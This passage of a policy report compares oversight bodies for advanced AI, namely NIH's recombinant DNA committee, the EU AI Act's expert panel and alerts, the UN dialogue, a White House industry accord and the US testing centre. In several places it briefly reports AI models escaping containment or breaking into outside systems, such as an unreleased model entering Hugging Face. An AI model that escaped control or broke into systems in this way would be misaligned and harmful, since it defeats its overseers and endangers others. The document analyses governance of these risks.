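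The RAC's role shrank as evidence accumulated. Years of experiments showed no sign of the feared hazards, so NIH kept relaxing the guidelines, and by the early 1980s most experiments never reached the committee. It later concentrated on gene therapy and approved the first authorised trial in 1990. In 1997 NIH took away its power to approve trials because the Food and Drug Administration was already reviewing them. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, renamed it and broadened its advisory role.

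The death of 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial in 1999 raised doubts about how well the weaker arrangement worked. NIH then discovered that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, though they had a duty to report all of them. Poor reporting may well have started before 1997, so the loss of the approval power is probably not the only cause. But researchers have less reason to be careful about reporting to a committee that can no longer delay their work.

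### How far the comparison holds for AI

The RAC's power over researchers came from public funding, but private companies pay for nearly all frontier models. A government could still make prior review a condition of public contracts or of access to publicly funded computers. Either condition would give it some influence, though probably less than NIH had over university laboratories that could hardly function without grants.

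The reviewers also had more information. They knew which virus a researcher wanted to put into which bacterium, and could work out roughly what might go wrong. A plan for training an AI model specifies the data and computing power but not what the finished model will be able to do, so reviewers who had to approve a training run would mostly be guessing. They could more easily judge the precautions, such as who can access the model, which networks it can use, and what result would make the company stop.

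Rivalry also makes a pause harder for AI developers, who lose customers if they delay. In 1974 the leading researchers were few and mostly knew one another, and they lost publications rather than customers by delaying.

Prior review seems better suited to dangerous tests than to whole models. Before the UK institute's tests of July 2026, a reviewer from outside the team could have asked what would stop the agents from attacking real people. The RAC's two tiers would be useful because developers run far too many experiments for a national committee to review. A committee inside each company or institute could check routine tests and pass unusual ones to the national committee.

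The RAC's history also offers an answer to the evidence dilemma. NIH set strict rules when the evidence was weak and loosened them as it learned more, so its early caution did no lasting harm to the field. This is a fairly strong argument for starting with prior review and relaxing it later, but it depends on regulators being willing to loosen the rules and on the evidence turning out to be reassuring. So far, the evidence on AI and hacking has not been reassuring.

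### The EU panel's power to raise an alert

The EU's AI Act gives a scientific panel of independent experts a formal way to warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel also advises the Office and has 60 members. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for two-year terms and publishes their declarations of interest.

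Governments insisted on national quotas, with at least one expert from every member state that had a suitable applicant. Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that this was realistic for countries as small as Malta and Cyprus. Zenner wanted people who had tested advanced models from outside the leading companies. The European Commission did find some, and its list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Bengio is also on the panel, so he now has a part in the UN's assessment of AI, the EU's enforcement and the *International AI Safety Report*.

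The panel's strongest tool is a *qualified alert*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and the European Commission's *Article 90* set out the procedure:

1. Members can start drafting an alert at any time, without waiting for the AI Office to ask. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's most closely regulated class, models with systemic risk.
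2. They write down the facts and their reasons, and name a contact at the developer.
3. At least a simple majority of the members, which means 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert.
4. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel. The Office has two weeks to deal with it, but the two weeks only start once the Office has all the information it has asked for.
5. The Office either closes the alert or uses its legal powers, after informing a board of national representatives.

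According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities are high enough, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. An alert of this second kind can therefore place a developer under extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, even if nothing has gone wrong.

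After an alert, the Office can demand documents, have the model evaluated, and then ask the developer for changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Before any request is made, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

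The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a single penalty.

The panel depends heavily on the office it is supposed to warn. The AI Office helps run its secretariat, and the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the Office requested, so they aren't paid for alerts they write on their own initiative. The panel also can't question a developer directly. An expert backed by a third of the members can ask the Office to request information from a developer, but the Office can refuse. The Office has to give reasons for refusing, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing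 an alert. Adding that requirement would be a small change and would make it harder for the Office to dismiss a warning it found inconvenient.

### What the EU panel has done so far

No alert had become public by early December 2026. The panel has influenced enforcement less formally. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

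On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about models that had escaped human control. It then contributed questions to a further request, which the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

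Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been filing the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission was asking new questions because it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Investigations were possible but had not begun.

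An alert would have added little here, because the Office was already asking questions and the panel was helping to write them. The power to issue alerts would matter more if the panel and the Office disagreed. A majority vote of the panel would then force the Office to decide within a fixed time, and closing the alert could embarrass the Office if the danger turned out to be real.

The panel's ability to act early is more doubtful. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters cites the Act's exemption for testing before release, which may cover the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. An alert about such a model might achieve little until the model was released. By then the panel, unlike the RAC, would be trying to stop something that had already started.

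### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN route has no such powers, even after release. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the UN Panel. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,000 people took part and 170 countries were represented, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. Every government has an equal seat, which matters most to countries that had little say in existing rules.

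The UN spent six months consulting beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* reports that in these submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help getting the skills and equipment to use AI. Most of the other groups ranked safety first. A panel that presents evidence of danger will therefore be addressing many governments whose main worry is being left out.

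The UN Panel presented its preliminary report at the meeting, a week after publishing it. One of its members, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told delegates that developing countries lack the capacity to assess models, audit their security and set standards. Song thought openly available models could help, because people can adapt them to local needs. The subject suited the audience because it connected the governments' wish for capacity with the panel's concern about safety.

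The Geneva meeting produced appeals rather than commitments, and no government took on a new duty to act on the panel's report. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) lists calls for adaptive rules, international cooperation, human rights and a move from abstract ethics to practical measures. Guterres asked governments and companies to sign a pledge on child safety. The assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, urged them to protect children without waiting for all 193 member states to agree on a framework.

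The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped that the meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment", after the city where countries signed the UN Charter in 1945. However, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Baerbock called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" and thought countries could not build the UN today. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) points to another obstacle in its title.

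A forum can still influence decisions by changing what governments consider normal, but this takes years and is hard to trace. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that Guterres endorsed the UN Panel's brief on loss of control the day it was published in September, and welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for a new institution. The brief may have helped the appeal, but the two came out at almost the same time, so the brief can't have done much to persuade the leaders who made the appeal.

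Two changes would make the Dialogue more useful without giving it new powers. The panel should publish its report at least two months before the next session in May 2027, because a week is too short for a ministry to study it, consult its experts and decide what to promise. The co-chairs could also ask each government to state in writing what it had done about the previous year's findings, so that everyone could see which governments had not answered.

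### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

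1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
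4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

In principle, this gives findings a clear path to someone with authority. An engineer who sees a model trying to break out of a test can tell the internal team, the auditor can check what the team did, and the board can order the company to stop. Unlike the UN Panel, boards have real power over executives.

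But auditors assess only whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what the controls are meant to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak safeguard was working as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a testing method, so two companies' audits may not be comparable.

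The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These could eventually give auditors something to measure a company against, but the companies would be writing the standards themselves. Inviting government testers and independent researchers would bring the meetings much closer to a standing joint body.

The accord sets no deadlines, names no auditors and has no penalties for companies that break their commitments. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later.

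### For and against self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation can point out that the accord took effect at once, whereas a law could take years and might require tests that are outdated by the time it passes. Developers also know their systems best and can adjust their controls without new legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant step that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to audits and reviews. Such broad support is an achievement, since Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call six weeks later.

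A public promise can also have unplanned legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised audits it never carried out would be taking a risk. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that on 30 September the FTC disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contain their models and disclose incidents. But the accord's loose wording would make a case harder to prove.

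Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster". AI Central is also scathing, arguing that the signatories already had all four layers and had spent September publicly asking for more than they signed. If Congress later copies the accord into law, the largest companies will have written a law that they already comply with, while smaller rivals pay to catch up.

The complaint that the accord contains nothing new seems largely right, though a public promise is harder to drop quietly than an internal policy. The worry about smaller rivals is weaker, because lawmakers could limit the duties to developers of frontier models, as Illinois has done with its audits. A start-up that builds on someone else's model would then pay nothing to comply.

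The auditors' independence is a more serious problem, because the companies choose them. Anthropic announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with the kind of access employees have. NPR found that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a business relationship. Such evaluators may see far more than an outsider with a few days' access, but their employer has a reason to please the client. The non-profit evaluator METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

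Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how thorough it must be. European law may already require some of this, but accounts differ. NPR reports that the AI Act only recommends outside evaluators for large developers, while Virkkunen described them as mandatory for very capable models. The Commission will have to settle this before it can penalise a developer for not using them.

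The biotechnology companies that voluntarily followed NIH's guidelines are the most encouraging precedent for the accord. But a public agency had written those guidelines, a committee outside the industry judged the difficult cases, and the companies knew that Congress might legislate if they refused. The AI companies have so far promised to follow their own rules, and the president who would have to sign a federal law has told them to police themselves.

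## Why some advisory bodies last and others are closed

The NIH committee on genetic engineering reviewed experiments for more than 40 years. The American and British AI institutes are three years old, and the American one already has its third name and no permanent director. Founders can call a body permanent, but to last it needs most of the following:

1. A legal base, such as a statute or treaty. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, explain that formal legal commitments make it costlier for a government to back out and harder to keep renegotiating the terms.
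2. A budget that covers several years.
3. Staff whom it can hire and keep, which is especially hard in AI because developers want the same people.
4. The right to publish without asking permission, since few people will defend a body whose work they never see.
5. Sponsors in more than one party or country, so that one election can't remove them all.

Three bodies show how much these conditions matter. The Office of Technology Assessment (*OTA*) advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995, the Global Partnership on AI (*GPAI*) grew out of a French-Canadian plan of 2018, and the Biden administration set up the US centre in November 2023.

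| | OTA | GPAI | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal base | A statute, still in force | A joint declaration by governments | No statute of its own |
| Budget | About $22 million a year at the end | Mainly Canadian and French money for two support centres | $10 million a year, plus a loan |
| Staff | About 200, with outside advisers | Volunteer experts, with staff at the support centres | Small, with an acting director |
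| Publishing | Yes, once its board agreed | Yes | Officials halted its model assessments in June 2026 |
| Sponsors | Both parties, until 1995 | 15 founding members | Both parties in Congress, but one administration controls it |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to get early warning of the likely good and bad effects of new technologies. Supporters of a standing joint body want something close to this for AI. Members of Congress felt outmatched by the executive branch, which had far more experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. A committee that asks AI developers about the safety of their own models has a similar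 problem.

The office began with support from both parties. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* points out that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president created it. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties.

A study usually began with a request from a congressional committee. If the board approved the request, the staff spent a year or two on the study, advised by a panel of outsiders who might include manufacturers, trade unionists, university scientists and campaigners. The panel criticised drafts but didn't have to agree with the final report, which the staff wrote. The report set out several options for Congress and the likely effects of each, without recommending one.

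The OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, or more than 30 a year. Some influenced legislation. In 1983, for example, the OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress stopped most private employers from doing so.

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years, with a programme of smaller government called the Contract With America. Abolishing Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would save very little, but it would show that Congress was willing to cut its own costs. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties, according to the OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Other critics found the office's reports slow, expensive or biased. Congress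 ended its funding in 1995.

The complaint about slowness was fair, because Congress could pass or reject a bill in less time than a full assessment took. The claim of duplication looks weaker in hindsight, since nobody took over the work on a similar scale. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The OTA's 750 documents include many short papers, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

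The balanced board didn't save the office, perhaps because one party had used it much more than the other. Most requests came through committee chairs, and Democrats had chaired every House committee for four decades. Many of the Republicans who arrived in 1995 had never asked the office for anything. The Congressional Research Service records the complaint that it served only a narrow group in Congress.

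The Office of Technology Assessment's online archive holds more than 100,000 pages of its reports. But when the office closed, Congress lost the people who knew how to run such studies, and its committees got out of the habit of asking for them. The Government Accountability Office did not open a dedicated science and technology office until 2019, with plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

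Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA. It could reopen the office by voting money for it and appointing a new board, but every attempt has failed. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget included none of it. The OTA has the strongest legal base of the three bodies and has still been closed for 31 years, which shows that a statute can't keep an advisory body open without a budget.

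### From a panel to a partnership

In December 2018 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. The United States was the only G7 country to refuse to join. Officials in Trump's first administration feared that the panel would be bureaucratic and lead to rules that held American companies back.

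The United States joined in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, presented the group as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. By then France and Canada had renamed it the Global Partnership on AI, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith noted that month. The group's role changed along with its name. Its working groups carried out practical projects on subjects such as responsible AI, data and the future of work, rather than producing an authoritative review of the science like the IPCC's. The partnership had no power to set rules.

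It is hard to tell how much of this was a concession to the United States. The new name came before the Americans joined. France and Canada may have changed the plan to win them over, or they may have found a looser partnership easier to organise anyway.

GPAI began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union. It brought together governments and experts from universities, companies and civil society, which makes it one of the few precedents for a standing joint body, though it didn't test unreleased models. Its experts wrote dozens of reports. In 2023 members of one project argued that before releasing a model, developers should have to provide a reliable way to detect its output. The EU's AI Act later required developers to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. The GPAI experts were among those who had pressed for such a rule.

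The partnership's main failure became clear after ChatGPT's release, when governments wanted an authoritative account of what advanced AI could do. This was roughly the job of the original panel, but instead of asking GPAI, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley Park and later created the UN Panel. A body that had spent the previous three years reviewing the science might have had a first report ready within months.

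In July 2024 GPAI merged its work with the OECD's, giving the combined partnership 44 member countries. The OECD has a treaty, a regular budget and professional staff, so the merger provided most of what GPAI had lacked. GPAI's work continued within a much larger organisation but became less visible.

Having sponsors in many countries helped GPAI survive, although its founders had to narrow its purpose to attract them. The IPCC, which has a more demanding task, has also benefited from having many sponsors. When the United States stopped paying its share in 2017, Macron promised that Europeans would make up the difference, and the IPCC finished its sixth cycle of reports. The OTA had no other funder to turn to because all its money came from one source.

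### The US centre's budget and leadership

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "Safety" from the US centre's name and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's main work stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

Its relations with outsiders changed more. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that an institute meant to work with universities and civil society as well as companies had become "industry's primary point of contact". The centre weakened its link with independent researchers while keeping the one with developers.

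The second new name followed Trump's September 2026 order that federal departments replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still hadn't done so in December. Two new names in 16 months suggest that administrations feel free to redefine the testing office, even partway through a term, though a change of name needn't harm it.

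The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress and also received a $10 million loan spread over two years, so Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its actual funds for 2026 closer to $15 million. By that estimate, its budget is about a sixth of the UK institute's, rather than an eighth. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The first was Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports instead that Burns was still going through the hiring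 process when the Commerce Department chose someone else. Any of these accounts would give a leading AI researcher reason to hesitate before taking the job.

The replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official described the appointment as interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since July.

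In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's executive order on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and allies to gain control of the work. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, argued that the centre should keep its power.

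The government finished its testing framework in August, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The centre did publish a useful joint test of a Chinese model in July and useful draft guidance on uplift studies in November, but neither shows the public how dangerous the newest American models are.

### Closer to the president

Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. In the spring of 2026 Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios, who now heads the White House science office, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked staff to report informally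 to a White House office.

Critics worry that political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry, which the president has asked to police itself. Kratsios now has authority over the government's main civilian evaluators, and his record gives the critics some reason to worry. In July 2025 he complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to set standards for measuring AI and leave the evaluations to industry, which is a reasonable view of what a standards agency should do.

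Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice is concerned that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and can draw attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Supporters of the move think that officials who work near the president will get more attention and perhaps more money. Some evidence supports this. The centre appears to have tested at least one of two Anthropic models a few days before the government temporarily barred foreigners from using them in June. Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be brought closer.

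Both sides may be right. Advisers who want to restrict a model will welcome a worrying test result, and those who want to release it will not, so the centre could gain influence mainly when its findings suit someone powerful. This influence also depends on personal relationships that end when people leave. The best protection would be for the centre to resume publishing its assessments of American models, without any dangerous details, so that outsiders could see when decision-makers ignored the evidence.

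The UK institute is far more secure, even though it has no founding statute. A Conservative government created it in 2023, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it, changing only "Safety" to "Security" in its name. Support from both main parties seems to have mattered more than a legal basis, though no government has yet disliked the institute's findings.

### Efforts to put the centre into law

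On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the US centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.

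The unanimous vote is encouraging, but an authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money. Congress must still provide it through annual spending bills, and it used one of those to close the OTA.

Other bills have tied the centre's future to harder disputes. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in November that House Republicans hoped to pass a broader AI bill, which would give the centre $100 million a year until 2029, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A related bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers and stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, has announced a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

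Some proposals would give the most important work to another agency. In November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The reviews would have legal force, unlike the centre's, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish much.

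Senator Mark Warner instead wants NIST to lead the testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that he and four other Democratic senators asked the administration in August to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework".

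Democrats will control both houses from January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. A short bill about the centre alone probably has the best chance, because members who disagree about state laws have already agreed on it in committee.

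Even a good law might not be enough to protect an advisory body. The Pentagon's office for testing new weapons has a legal duty to put its annual reports online. In 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts of about 74% to its staff and nearly 80% to its budget. By August 2026 the office had taken its reports off the public web (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). An official gave the reason that foreign adversaries could use AI to find patterns of weakness in them.

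That danger may be real, but it could justify withholding almost any test of a weapon or an AI model. The law at least gave members of Congress something specific to demand when they wrote to Hegseth. A law for the US centre should require it to send full results to Congress and publish a version without the sensitive details by a fixed date.

### When a body should end

The best argument for making advisory bodies permanent is that temporary ones lose their institutional memory when they close. For example, the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a temporary body. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. It delivered a final report of more than 750 pages in March 2021, and Congress adopted many of its recommendations. The commission closed in October 2021, 14 months before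 ChatGPT appeared.

The deadline probably helped, because the commissioners had no organisation to protect and had to persuade Congress before they left. But when the technology changed, nobody had the job of checking which parts of the report were now wrong.

A permanent body has the opposite weakness, because its staff have a reason to keep believing in the problem their jobs depend on. Even honest people who have spent five years building tests for biological weapons will tend to think that such tests matter, and they may be slow to notice that another danger has become more serious. Fear of closure can also make a body timid. An institute that depends on one minister for money and on a few companies for access may avoid findings that would upset them.

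NIH's committee on genetic engineering avoided the first problem fairly well, since NIH scaled back the committee's reviews as the evidence became more reassuring. A committee left to judge its own usefulness might have decided differently.

Under a 1972 US law, most advisory committees that federal agencies set up expire after two years unless someone renews them. Fixed terms remove committees that nobody needs, but they also let an administration close an inconvenient one by doing nothing. Shorter terms increase this risk because they require more renewals. If a body has a 90% chance of surviving each renewal, it has a 59% chance of surviving the five it would face in ten years of two-year terms (0.9⁵). With five-year terms, it would face two renewals in the same period and have an 81% chance of surviving both.

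A review clause seems better for a body that has to follow successive generations of models. Every five years or so, outside reviewers would examine whether its tests had predicted anything, whether its reports had influenced decisions, and whether another organisation now did the job better. They would publish their findings, and the body would continue unless its sponsors voted to close it. An unfriendly government could still end it, but would have to do so openly.

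Individual members and tasks can have shorter terms than the organisation. If a third of the experts left each year, newcomers would arrive regularly and most of the panel would still remember the previous report. The UN Panel's terms, by contrast, all end on the same day in 2029. Each test could also expire after a year or two unless the staff showed that it was still useful. The best models had solved nearly all of the UK institute's hacking tasks by the spring of 2026, so those tasks would have been early candidates for replacement.
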